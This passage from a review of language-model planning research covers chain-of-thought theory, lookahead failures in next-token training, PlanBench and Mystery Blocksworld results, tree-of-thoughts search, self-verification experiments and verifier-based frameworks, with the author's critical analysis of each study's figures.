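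He and colleagues also gave the problem to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, as a series of rotations of an object. When it could finish its chain of thought, the largest model got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight. With filler or no chain, no model exceeded 3%. They present this as confirmation of the theory, but a four-layer network can easily compute four rotations. Without a chain, the Qwen3 models did equally badly on two other versions of the problem that a shallow circuit can solve. Something else must therefore explain their failure, such as a lack of training on the task or difficulty using the long table of rotations in the prompt.

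### What this means for planning

The theorems that favour written steps show that suitable parameters exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal note that this does not imply that training will find them. Feng and colleagues got encouraging results with small models. Three-layer models trained on written solutions reached near-perfect accuracy on four tasks, while models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60%, even with five layers. But each model was trained on a million examples, which is very different from showing an existing model a few examples in a prompt.

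Planning also has a limit that training cannot remove. Tom Bylander proved in the early 1990s that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Transformers that write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P, so none of them can decide every planning problem unless P equals PSPACE. Sometimes the plan itself is too long to write in that many steps. For example, if each action adds one to a binary number with *n* digits, getting from all zeros to all ones takes 2ⁿ − 1 actions.

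The same limit applies to classical planners and to any other program that must finish in polynomial time. It concerns the worst cases, which may not resemble the problems people want solved.

Planning can be much easier in particular domains. In Blocksworld, a chain of thought of polynomial length is more than long enough to carry out the unstack-and-rebuild method. But Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau showed in 1992 that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so a method that did this quickly on every instance would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems that have no known fast method. A model could therefore be excellent at finding valid Blocksworld plans and still have no efficient way to find the shortest ones.

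A plan is a series of written steps, so even a model that writes only the actions makes another pass through its layers for each token, and can use the actions so far to work out the current state. The first action is the hardest to choose, because the model may have to look far ahead and has not yet written anything.

### When training does not teach lookahead

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built an experiment around this difficulty in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. In their task, several paths lead outwards from a central point and never meet again. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the centre and a goal, which is the end of one path. The model must write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first move is a choice, because after that there is just one way to go. That choice is easy to work out by starting at the goal and following the links backwards.

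The experiments used a small GPT-style transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture, both trained from scratch, along with a fine-tuned version of the already trained GPT-2 Large. Each model was trained on 200,000 examples and tested on new graphs of the same shape. The models reached perfect accuracy on the training examples, but on new graphs they did no better than picking a path at random, scoring about 50% with two paths and 20% with five.

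Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the standard method of training, in which a model learns to predict each token of the correct answer while seeing all the correct tokens before it. From the second move on, the model can find the previous point in the list of links and copy the point that follows, which takes no lookahead. Once it has learned this trick, it can learn to search only from the first move of each example. That move is a poor signal because a backward search with one wrong step usually gives a wrong first move, so training doesn't reward partial progress. To check this explanation, they started the models on a random path from the centre. The models nearly always followed it to its end, whether or not the goal was there.

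The models make their mistake at the first move, so the failure doesn't come from errors building up over a long plan. It also doesn't come from a limit on what the networks can represent, since accuracy rose sharply when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models to write the same path backwards, from the goal to the centre. Even models trained from scratch could then solve the task. Hiding the earlier part of the answer during training, to prevent the copying trick, worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most the models could not even fit the training examples.

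Later work supports the diagnosis and offers another remedy. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) repeated the test on four graph shapes, and ordinary next-token training did poorly on all of them. Models also trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy on the largest graph, which had five paths of length five. Models trained to predict several future tokens at once failed on that graph.

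Both experiments used artificial graphs and models that had to give the path immediately. If a model first wrote the path backwards and then copied it out in the right order, every token would be easy to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan see no conflict with the theoretical results in favour of chains of thought, because their training examples contained only the finished path, without the backward search that would have produced it.

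## Blocksworld tests from 2022 to 2024: failures, disguised problems and prompts that did not generalise

The graph experiments used models that researchers had trained for the purpose, but the public argument was mostly about commercial models. Much of the evidence came from one test set, *PlanBench*. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) complained that claims about planning by language models usually rested on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model has planned or has recalled something from its training text. They built the test from the kinds of formal problem used in competitions between classical planners.

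### How PlanBench works

A program generates a random starting arrangement and a goal in PDDL, and a classical planner solves the problem. Templates then turn each fact and action into an English phrase, such as "the red block is clear". For the basic planning task, the prompt gives the rules, one solved problem with its plan, and a new problem. The model has to put each action on its own line and finish with a fixed marker, so that another program can turn the answer back into PDDL for VAL to check. Any valid plan counts, even if it differs from the planner's. In one published example, GPT-4's plan passed even though it moved a block unnecessarily and used six actions instead of four.

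PlanBench has 600 Blocksworld problems, 285 problems about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane, and disguised versions of both. These yield about 26,250 prompts for eight tasks. Only the first two tasks in the table are full planning tasks, and the rest test related skills. The table shows Blocksworld scores for GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT-3.

| Task | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
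|---|---|---|
| Produce a valid plan | 34% | 7% |
| Produce a cheapest plan | 33% | 6% |
| Judge a plan and explain any fault | 59% | 12% |
| Predict the state after a given series of actions | 32% | 1% |
| Replan after an unexpected change | 48% | 7% |
| Extend the pattern in an example plan to a new problem | 28% | 10% |
| Reuse the opening of an example plan | 65% | 17% |
| Solve the example problem again with its goals in a different order | 77% | 78% |

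The last row mostly measures copying, because the plan in the prompt already solves the new problem. The weaker model copied it just as well as GPT-4. The row on predicting states is more informative. That task involves no choice of actions, yet GPT-4 did no better on it than on planning. The scoring is strict, since one wrong fact makes the whole state count as wrong, but a model that loses track of the blocks this often will struggle to plan whatever its other abilities.

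People found the problems fairly easy. In their 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 volunteers one Blocksworld problem each, with the same rules and a worked example, and 39 (78%) produced a valid plan. They also rechecked GPT-4's plans while ignoring all preconditions and delete effects, so any action could run at any time and no fact ever became false. A plan then passed if its actions produced each missing goal fact at some point. About 39% of the plans still failed because they never put at least one block where the goal required it, so slips such as forgetting to empty the hand can't explain all of GPT-4's failures.

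### The same problems under other names

A model might do well on Blocksworld because its training text contained many problems about stacking blocks. To test for this, PlanBench includes Mystery Blocksworld, in which unrelated words replace the names of the actions and facts. Drew McDermott had already introduced similarly disguised domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners had no built-in knowledge of particular domains.

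| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up A | Attack A |
| Put down A | Succumb A |
| Unstack B from A | Feast B from A |
| Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |
| A is clear | Province A |
| A is on the table | Planet A |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand holds A | Pain A |
| A is on B | A craves B |

The six-action plan for the three-block problem becomes "feast B from A, succumb B, attack A, overcome A from B, attack C, overcome C from A". The prompt still states every rule. For instance, attack A requires province A, planet A and harmony to be true, and it makes all three false and pain A true.

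Renaming leaves the logic intact because a plan's validity depends only on comparisons between sets of facts. Let *f* be a renaming that never gives two things the same name. Then the preconditions pre(*a*) of an action *a* satisfy pre(*a*) ⊆ *s* in a state *s* exactly when *f*(pre(*a*)) ⊆ *f*(*s*), and the renamed action leads from *f*(*s*) to the renamed next state. A renamed plan is therefore valid exactly when the original is, and the shortest valid plan has the same length.

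GPT-4's accuracy collapsed all the same. These are the numbers of problems it solved, out of 600, in the 2023 study:

| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| One example with its plan | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| One example that also tracks the state | 214 | 54 | not reported |

From this Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that any planning the models managed probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning "should be robust to name change". They also reported that chain-of-thought prompting made no significant difference. That is right for ordinary names, where tracking the state solved only eight more problems than the plain example did. But with misleading words it raised the number of valid plans from 26 to 54, which is more than chance would easily explain. The written steps helped most where the names were no help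 to the model, although a score of 9% is still very poor.

The fall proves that GPT-4 was relying on something other than the stated rules, because both versions state the rules in full, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 was recalling memorised plans. Ordinary words could help a model keep track of the state, since "holding" implies that the hand isn't empty, and misleading words could confuse it. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) compares Mystery Blocksworld to a "wug test", in which psychologists ask children for the plural of an invented word to see whether they know the rule. Unlike "wug", however, the words in Mystery Blocksworld, such as "attack" and "feast", already have meanings that could mislead a model.

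In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 a dictionary for the unfamiliar words in the disguised problems. The prompt explained that "harmony" means an empty hand, translated all the other terms, and suggested working in ordinary language before translating the answer back. GPT-4 still reached only 10%, which suggests that the unfamiliar words were not the only obstacle. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could not combine translation with planning, even though it could often do each separately. It is weaker evidence about the planning itself, because a translation mistake in either direction also ruins the plan.

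Later experiments showed that accuracy depends heavily on the choice of replacement words. For *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 more sets of names and tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 300 four-block problems under each set. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the names suggested a coherent activity of their own, such as gardening or a court case, or were pairs of opposites such as "open" and "close". Incoherent mixtures of words were easier. The logic was the same every time, so the drop in accuracy partly measures how strongly the new words suggest a different story.

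Random strings avoid that problem, but a model may still recognise the puzzle. When Kharlapenko and colleagues used them, QwQ-32B identified the puzzle as Blocksworld in its reasoning trace and solved problems in about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. They suspect that its training data included a version of Mystery Blocksworld, though it may have worked out from the rules that the puzzle was Blocksworld. Either way, accuracy on disguised problems can rise without any change in a model's ability to plan in an unfamiliar domain.

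Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names gradually. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, with a growing share of the names turned into meaningless tokens:

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| All | 40.0% |

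With so few problems, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 52% to 80% with the original names and 26% to 55% with none of them, but the overall decline is still fairly clear. The model's 40% success rate with no meaningful names is more surprising, because no ordinary model in the 2024 study reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. However, these problems were easier. Debnath and colleagues drew them from a pool of 126 in which the median shortest plan had four actions and 15 problems needed no action because the goal already held. They attribute the decline to difficulty in interpreting the vocabulary, and that explanation fits their result at least as well as memorised plans do.

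Google's safety filter blocked Gemini 1.5 Pro from answering Mystery Blocksworld prompts, which repeatedly mention attacks and pain. The filter rated the exchange as having a medium probability of dangerous content.

### Five prompts, from general to specific

In "Chain of Thoughtlessness", Stechly and colleagues kept the ordinary wording and varied the number of blocks, which the disguised problems had left unchanged. Their task was about as simple as a planning task can be. All the blocks start on the table, and the goal is a single stack in a given order. A model only has to pick up the block that goes second from the bottom, stack it, and continue upwards, which takes 2(*n* − 1) actions for *n* blocks. It never has to undo a move or search for a clever one.

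They wrote five chain-of-thought prompts, each suited to a narrower set of problems than the one before:

1. "Let's think step by step", with no example, which fits any question.
2. An explanation of what makes a plan correct, with an example that states the facts before and after each action. With suitable examples, this works for any domain that PDDL can describe.
3. The universal unstack-and-rebuild recipe, which solves every Blocksworld problem.
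4. Worked examples of building one stack from loose blocks, which fit only the task in the test.
5. The same, but only for stacks in one fixed alphabetical order.

The test had 261 problems, with stacks of 3 to 20 blocks. With no examples and no request for steps, GPT-4 solved 3.8% of them. That is far below its 35% on PlanBench, where no problem has more than five blocks. The two most general prompts brought no meaningful improvement. The results for the recipe and the stacking examples were much better, and the table sets them beside solved stacking examples that show the plan without any working:

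| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking examples, plans only | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Universal recipe with working | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Stacking examples with working | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The comparison between the first and last rows matters most for the debate, because both kinds of prompt show the model the task and the format. Including the working added 50 points for GPT-4, 23 for GPT-4-Turbo and 9 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. So chain-of-thought prompting can greatly increase the number of valid plans, at least when the prompt spells out a suitable procedure and the task needs no search.

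Accuracy fell quickly once the required stack was taller than the two or three blocks in the examples. A person who understands how to stack three blocks can stack twenty, so Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the general procedure from the demonstrations, and that the gains depended on prompts that people had carefully engineered for a very specific class of problem. They also objected that someone who can write out a correct procedure for such a narrow task hardly needs a language model to carry it out.

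They then tested GPT-4-Turbo on longer versions of three tasks from the earlier chain-of-thought literature. When given worked examples, it remained almost perfect at tracking coin flips, but its accuracy at joining the last letters of words and at nested arithmetic fell as the problems grew longer than the examples. The coin result suggests that the nature of each step matters as well as the number of steps. Tracking a coin only requires remembering which of two states it is in, while building a string of letters or simplifying a long expression requires correctly copying text that keeps changing.

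### Whether the conclusion follows

The middle row of the table doesn't fit well with the claim that only very specific prompts help. The universal recipe, which covers every possible Blocksworld problem, raised GPT-4's score from 3.8% to 51.3%. The narrower stacking examples scored only eight points higher, a gap that could partly be chance with 261 problems. With Claude 3 Opus, they scored 13 points lower. If specificity mattered most, the narrower prompt should have done clearly better with all three models.

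The paper's conclusion still holds in one sense. A recipe for Blocksworld covers every Blocksworld problem but few other planning problems, and whoever writes it must already know how to solve all the problems it covers. The prompt that only explains and tracks states could be used in an unfamiliar domain, but it did not help much. The test was also easy, because every problem began with all the blocks on the table and the first half of the recipe, taking the existing stacks apart, was never needed. The 51.3% result shows that GPT-4 could often use a general prompt on simple cases, but not how well it would have done on more complicated ones.

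The decline with height may not show pattern matching, because a small chance of error on each action would also make longer plans fail more often. If there were equal numbers of problems at every height from 3 to 20 blocks, an error rate of about 2.6% per action would produce GPT-4's average score of 59.3%. It would then succeed on 90% of the three-block stacks and 36% of the twenty-block ones. A sudden drop just after three blocks would be better evidence of copying.

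Most of the stack heights in the test were well beyond those in the examples, so unless most of the problems used small stacks, GPT-4 must have built many stacks taller than three blocks to average 59.3%. That would mean it learned something that extends past the examples, even if it could not apply it reliably.

Stechly and colleagues reject the explanation that models fail because slips accumulate, citing the arithmetic test in which five models got all 118 single steps right. There are 118 possible steps because every intermediate result in the problems is a whole number from 1 to 9, which allows 36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions.

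This test leaves out the bracket-finding and copying that a long expression requires, and it can't exclude occasional random slips. A model that got 2.5% of such steps wrong at random would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 118 right, but it would get a 30-step expression right less than half the time. So the result rules out ignorance of basic arithmetic as the cause, but not accumulated slips.

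"Pattern matching" is also too vague a diagnosis to test, because matching patterns is part of doing the task correctly. To build a stack from a demonstration, a model has to recognise the pattern in the example and repeat it with different blocks. The evidence is good enough to support a narrower finding, that in 2024 three leading models could not reliably carry out a short, repetitive procedure at several times the length of the demonstrations. That is a serious weakness in a planner, but it concerns execution, because the procedure left the models almost no planning to do.

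### More examples, and training on solved problems

Showing the model many more solved problems can also raise its scores. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, using problems of three to seven blocks. Each example contained only a problem and its finished plan, with no intermediate reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from almost zero with one example to 43% with 200. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 35% with one example to 48% with 40, but adding more examples after that made no difference or lowered the score.

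Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on large problems after small examples than after large ones. It solved 36.3% of problems with eight or nine blocks after 70 examples with three to seven blocks, but only 18.4% after 70 examples with eight or nine. This is hard to explain if the models only imitate the nearest example. Shorter plans may be easier to learn from because they contain fewer distracting details.

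Training had a far larger effect. In their 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues had trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 solved problems, which took it from 1% to 20% on the PlanBench set, and they described the benefit as limited. Bohnet and colleagues had a training set of 25,500 problems with three to seven blocks, each with an optimal plan from a classical planner. They used it to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 S, a small model, and made further versions with larger problems:

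| Blocks in the training problems | Tested on 3–7 blocks | Tested on 8–9 blocks | Tested on 8–20 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–7 | 96.3% | 81.6% | 34.2% |
| 8–9 | 96.0% | 92.6% | not reported |
| 8–20 | 98.3% | not reported | 67.0% |

Without fine-tuning, the same model solved only 12.4% of problems with three to seven blocks, even with 70 examples in its prompt. The network was therefore capable of producing plans for the small Blocksworld problems that language models had failed to solve, but it needed fine-tuning on thousands of examples of the right kind, and prompting alone could not provide the same benefit.

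Bohnet and colleagues say that their positive results on generalisation contrast with those of Stechly and colleagues. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds because neither group tested the other's method. Stechly and colleagues put a few worked procedures in a prompt, while Bohnet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on finished plans. Both sets of results also suggest that models succeed less often as the number of blocks grows. The fine-tuned model transferred well from seven blocks to eight or nine, but its success rate fell to 34.2% across the range of 8 to 20, with lower rates on larger problems. Training on the larger problems recovered only about half of the loss.

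When the model trained on three to seven blocks failed on larger problems by breaking a rule, it usually did so early in the plan. The researchers suggest that difficult unfamiliar problems overwhelm it from the start, which would fit the earlier point that the first action is the hardest to choose. But a constant error rate would also produce mostly early failures, because plans that fail early never reach the later steps as valid plans. With a 5% chance of error at every action, half of the 40-action plans that failed would do so within about the first 11 actions. Separating the two explanations would require measuring the error rate at each step among plans that were still valid.

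Even the scores on small problems depended on the wording of the prompt. On PlanBench's three-block problems, with one example in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 30% when the text was in English and 60% when it was in PDDL. GPT-4 had done better in English in 2023, scoring 34% against 12.5% in PDDL. Bohnet and colleagues also found that Gemini did better when they replaced "My plan is as follows" with a request for the plan as plain text without formatting. A difference of a few points between two models on PlanBench is therefore weak evidence that one plans better than the other.

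These experiments tested models from 2024 or earlier, and scores were already rising. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues ran ten ordinary language models on the 600 PlanBench problems. The best, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% with no example in the prompt, compared with 35% for GPT-4. Adding an example lowered LLaMA's score to 47.3% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 40.1% to 23%. Scores on Mystery Blocksworld barely improved. The gap between plain and disguised problems persisted in later ordinary models. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, from 2025, solved 92% of their four-block problems when it wrote out its steps, but 18% of the disguised ones. In the same month as the ten-model comparison, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 97.8% on PlanBench's plain problems and 52.8% on the disguised ones. By 2026, leading models were competing with classical planners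 on far larger problems.

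## Tree of thoughts and outside search, 2023 to 2026: how much of the gain belongs to the model

In all of these tests the model wrote its plan in one pass, so a bad first move stayed in the plan. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) put GPT-4 inside a conventional search program that could go back and try something else. The program stored several partial solutions, had the model extend and rate them, and decided which ones to pursue. On a number puzzle, GPT-4's success rate rose from 4% with chain-of-thought prompting to 74%. Much of the debate since has been about how much of that gain to credit to the model and how much to the search program.

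### How a tree of thoughts works

Whoever sets up the search first decides what counts as a thought, or one step of a solution. It could be an equation in a number puzzle, a word in a crossword, or a short plan for an essay. A thought should be small enough for the model to suggest several good and different ones, but large enough to rate meaningfully, which a single token usually isn't.

The program can get candidate thoughts in two ways. It can run the same prompt several times and collect the continuations, which works well when each thought is a paragraph. For short thoughts, independent runs would often produce duplicates, so the program prompts the model for a list of possible next steps in one reply.

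The model then rates the partial solutions in response to a prompt. It can judge each one separately, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or compare several and vote for the best. In older search systems, programmers wrote the rating rules by hand or trained a separate model to do the rating.

The last part of the method is the order of the search. A partial solution is the sequence *s* = [*x*, *z*₁, …, *zᵢ*], where *x* is the problem and *z*₁, …, *zᵢ* are the thoughts so far. In the breadth-first version, the program adds every proposed thought to every partial solution it has kept at each level, has the model rate the results, and keeps the *b* best. In the depth-first version, it follows the most promising path until the path is complete or its rating falls too low, then backs up and tries the next option. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting amounts to a tree with a single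 branch.

### One game, worked through

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. Yao and colleagues use 4, 9, 10 and 13 as an example. A thought is one equation, which replaces two of the remaining numbers with their result, so every solution takes three thoughts. This is part of the tree for that game:

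| Level | Proposed equation | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 2 | 10 − 4 = 6, after 13 − 9 | 4, 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 + 4 = 8, after 13 − 9 | 8, 10 | No |
| 2 | 13 − 9 = 4, after 10 − 4 | 4, 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Solved |

The program does not have the last column, so GPT-4 has to estimate it by trying a few quick combinations and judging whether the numbers are too big or too small. The program prompts GPT-4 for each rating three times and keeps the five best candidates at each level.

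These ratings can be badly wrong. *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?*, a 2025 study of such methods, has a model verify unfinished games, as GPT-4 does in the tree. In one example, the model gave its top score to 6, 9 and 10, which add up to 25 but can't be combined to make 24. Rating a good position too low does more damage than rating a dead end too high. The dead end only wastes one of the five places, but the breadth-first program never returns to a position it has dropped.

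A model that writes a single chain of thought has to commit to its first equation. In about 60% of GPT-4's chain-of-thought attempts, that equation made it impossible to reach 24.

### The results with GPT-4

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 games from a website that orders them by how long people take to solve each one, and tested GPT-4 on games 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard. The direct prompt contained five solved games, and the chain-of-thought prompt added the three intermediate equations to each.

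| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, average of 100 attempts | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought, average of 100 attempts | 4.0% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains of thought | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, then up to ten revisions when wrong | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% |
| Tree that keeps one candidate per level | 45% |
| Tree that keeps five candidates per level | 74% |

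"Best of 100" means that a game counts as solved if any of the 100 attempts is right. If GPT-4 had a 7.3% chance on every game, 100 independent attempts would almost certainly include a correct one. The actual figure was 33%, so GPT-4 solved some games repeatedly and failed all 100 attempts on the rest. A search that forces the model to consider different first moves can help most on the games it failed every time.

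The tree cost $0.74 per game, compared with $0.47 for 100 chains of thought and $0.13 for 100 direct answers. These figures don't quite fit the published token counts, which list fewer tokens for the tree than for the 100 chains of thought, both in prompts (1,400 against 2,200) and in output (5,500 against 6,700). The tree's prompt count is the more likely error, because the program sends a new prompt whenever it extends or rates a position.

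On 20 small crosswords, a depth-first search raised the share of correct words from 15.6% with chain-of-thought prompting to 60%, and completed four of the puzzles. Without backtracking, the share fell to 20%, so most of the gain depended on being able to undo a choice. Poor ratings held the search back here too. GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete word, for a misspelling of "agenda", and such misjudgements led the program to abandon correct grids. With this pruning switched off, the search found three solutions it had otherwise missed, but did worse overall because it wasted more of its 100 steps.

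The creative writing results are less convincing. GPT-4 had to write four paragraphs, each ending in a given random sentence. In the tree-of-thoughts version, it wrote five plans, voted for one, wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. GPT-4 rated the coherence of these passages at 7.56 out of 10 on average, against 6.93 for chain of thought, where it wrote one plan and then a passage, and 6.19 for a passage written directly. Some of the researchers also compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each, and preferred tree of thoughts in 41 cases and chain of thought in 21. But asking GPT-4 to revise its direct draft raised that score to 7.67, slightly above tree of thoughts.

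Tree search adds little on ordinary word problems. It raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90% on 100 GSM8K questions. With the much smaller LLaMA3-8B, *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) reports 83.0% for a tree and 87.3% for a majority vote over 32 chains of thought, and the vote used half as many tokens. The large gains from tree search came on puzzles where an early choice can make the rest of the solution fail.

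### 150 guesses and a perfect checker

A much simpler method comes close to the tree's score. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 the same 100 games and repeatedly asked for a complete answer with the same prompt. A short program checked the arithmetic of each answer and ended the attempts at the first correct one. The model solved 28% of the games within 15 attempts, 42% within 25 and 70% within 150.

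They chose 150 attempts because the $0.74 spent on the tree search would pay for about 150 chains of thought. But they ran direct answers, which are much cheaper, and 150 of those cost about $0.20 at the prices Yao and colleagues paid. By that estimate, repeated guessing scored within four points of the tree search for roughly a quarter of the money.

Oddly, though, 25 attempts in one study solved a larger share of games than 100 attempts in the other (42% against 33%). Single-attempt accuracy was about the same, at 5% and 7.3% respectively, though the 5% rests on only one attempt per game. The difference must come from how the successes were spread across games. A model that always solves the same seven games out of 100 will still have solved only seven after 100 attempts at each, while a model with a 7% chance on every game will have solved nearly all of them.

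The prompts may explain the gap between 33% and 70%. Yao and colleagues included five solved games in each prompt, while Stechly and colleagues included none. The examples may have steered GPT-4 towards the same few kinds of solution. The studies may also have used different versions of GPT-4 or sampled with different amounts of randomness. Stechly and colleagues compare their 70% only with the tree's 74% and do not discuss the 33%. Settling the question would require running both prompts on the same model. For now, 33% looks too low as a measure of what repeated guessing can do, and 70% may depend on a favourable prompt.

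The comparison with the tree is also uneven, because repeated guessing had a perfect checker, while the tree relied on GPT-4's own ratings of positions and returned an answer from the highest-rated one. Without a checker, taking the most common answer from repeated guesses solved only 9% of the games in one study and 6% in the other. But a Game of 24 answer is trivial to check, and the tree could use the same checker, so a fairer test would give both methods the checker and the same budget.

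Stechly and colleagues acknowledge that the tree makes the model's job easier, because GPT-4 only has to propose single steps while the program combines them. They also say their results show why such techniques don't scale beyond the simplest toy problems. That claim goes further than the evidence, which comes from the same small puzzle.

### GPT-4 as its own judge

Their main experiments tested whether GPT-4 could improve its answers by checking them. GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate prompt asked it whether the solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong. If GPT-4 judged the solution correct, that was the final answer. Otherwise, it tried again with the criticism and all earlier attempts in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, a sound verifier checked the solutions instead. For the planning problems, this verifier was VAL.

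They used 100 problems of each kind. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour.

| Problems | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier reports only "wrong" | Verifier names the first error | 15 fresh attempts with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
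| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four kinds of problem. The drop was large for graph colouring but small for the other two, at two and four problems out of 100. On Blocksworld, the one ordinary planning task, self-checking raised the score by 15 points.

To see why graph colouring went so badly, the researchers measured GPT-4's checking separately. It rejected 95.8% of correct colourings. A typical mistake was to claim a link that did not exist between two points of the same colour. The loop therefore threw away good answers and ended on a later, often worse one. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected 97.1% of valid plans. Its overall checking accuracy there was 79.6%, barely above the 79.4% that a checker would have scored by rejecting everything. In graph colouring, its accuracy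 was 72.4%, and rejecting everything would have scored 76.4%.

Checking was much better on the Game of 24, with 20.7% false rejections and 87% overall accuracy. But most of those test answers were artificial, and accuracy was only 71% on answers that GPT-4 had written itself. If 5 of 100 proposed answers are right, a checker with roughly these error rates approves four of the right ones and about 28 of the wrong ones. False approvals cause most of the errors in this case because so few of the proposals are correct.

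GPT-4 had to give these Game of 24 verdicts without first writing out any working. When Stechly and colleagues told it to think step by step before judging, its accuracy on the full set of answers rose to 98.8%, and the whole loop solved 32% of the games instead of 3%. With a sound verifier that reported errors, the loop solved 38%. The step-by-step checks needed 17 times as much output, but they made GPT-4's verdicts helpful rather than harmful. This large gain did not carry over to the other problems. In graph colouring the loop still solved nothing, and in Blocksworld it scored 53%, against 55% without the steps.

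Stechly and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback made little difference, and that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. That fits three rows of the table. In Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 scored 87% when the verifier named the first error, 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong, and 68% with fresh attempts. GPT-4 could evidently use a specific correction to repair a plan written in terms it knew. In Mystery Blocksworld, where it rarely produced anything close to a valid plan, such corrections did not help.

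### Writing the search code once

Calling a language model at every step of a search takes a lot of computation and loses the guarantees that make search attractive. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Thought of Search* that a tree of thoughts is neither sound nor complete, because the model may propose a step that breaks the rules and the program may drop the only route to a solution. A checker could reject illegal steps, but a program that can identify legal steps can usually generate them too, so the search would no longer need the model.

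They therefore used GPT-4 only to write code. For the Game of 24, they asked it for two Python functions. The successor function takes a list of numbers and returns every list that results from replacing a pair with its sum, difference, product or quotient. The goal test checks whether a list contains only the number 24. An ordinary breadth-first search then uses these functions to look for a solution without calling the model.

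With four numbers there are six pairs and up to six results for each, since subtraction and division can go either way round. That makes 36 positions after the first step. Three numbers allow 18 continuations and two allow six, so the whole tree has at most

1 + 36 + 36 × 18 + 36 × 18 × 6 = 4,573

positions. A laptop can go through all of them in a few milliseconds.

Katz and colleagues repeated the exercise five times. GPT-4 needed an average of 1.2 exchanges to write a correct successor function and one exchange to write a correct goal test. Each version then solved all 1,361 solvable games and correctly reported that the remaining one has no solution. Running the full set took 1.9 to 6.8 seconds, less than a single GPT-4 call, which takes about seven. By their count, tree of thoughts makes about 100 calls per game, which would be about 136,000 for the same set.

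This comparison is strong evidence against using tree of thoughts to solve the Game of 24 in practice, but weaker evidence against using it for problems whose rules are hard to write down, such as crosswords. Katz and colleagues solved all 20 crosswords with code from GPT-4, but they assumed that each clue came with ten possible answers, one of them correct. Their code only had to fit the letters together. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 also had to think of the words, which is the part of a crossword that calls for a language model.

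The method also needed a programmer who understood the problem well enough to spot errors in the code and report them to the model. Later work replaced that person with automatic tests. Either way, GPT-4 contributes by turning a description of a problem into a formal one, which is valuable but involves no search by the model.

### Guessing, testing and criticising

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose a larger role for the model. It generates a complete candidate plan, which a set of critics then checks. "Hard" critics, such as VAL, test whether the plan is correct, and "soft" critics assess qualities such as style or fit with the user's preferences. A controller combines their feedback into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The system releases a plan only when it passes every hard critic, so its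 plans are as reliable as those critics.

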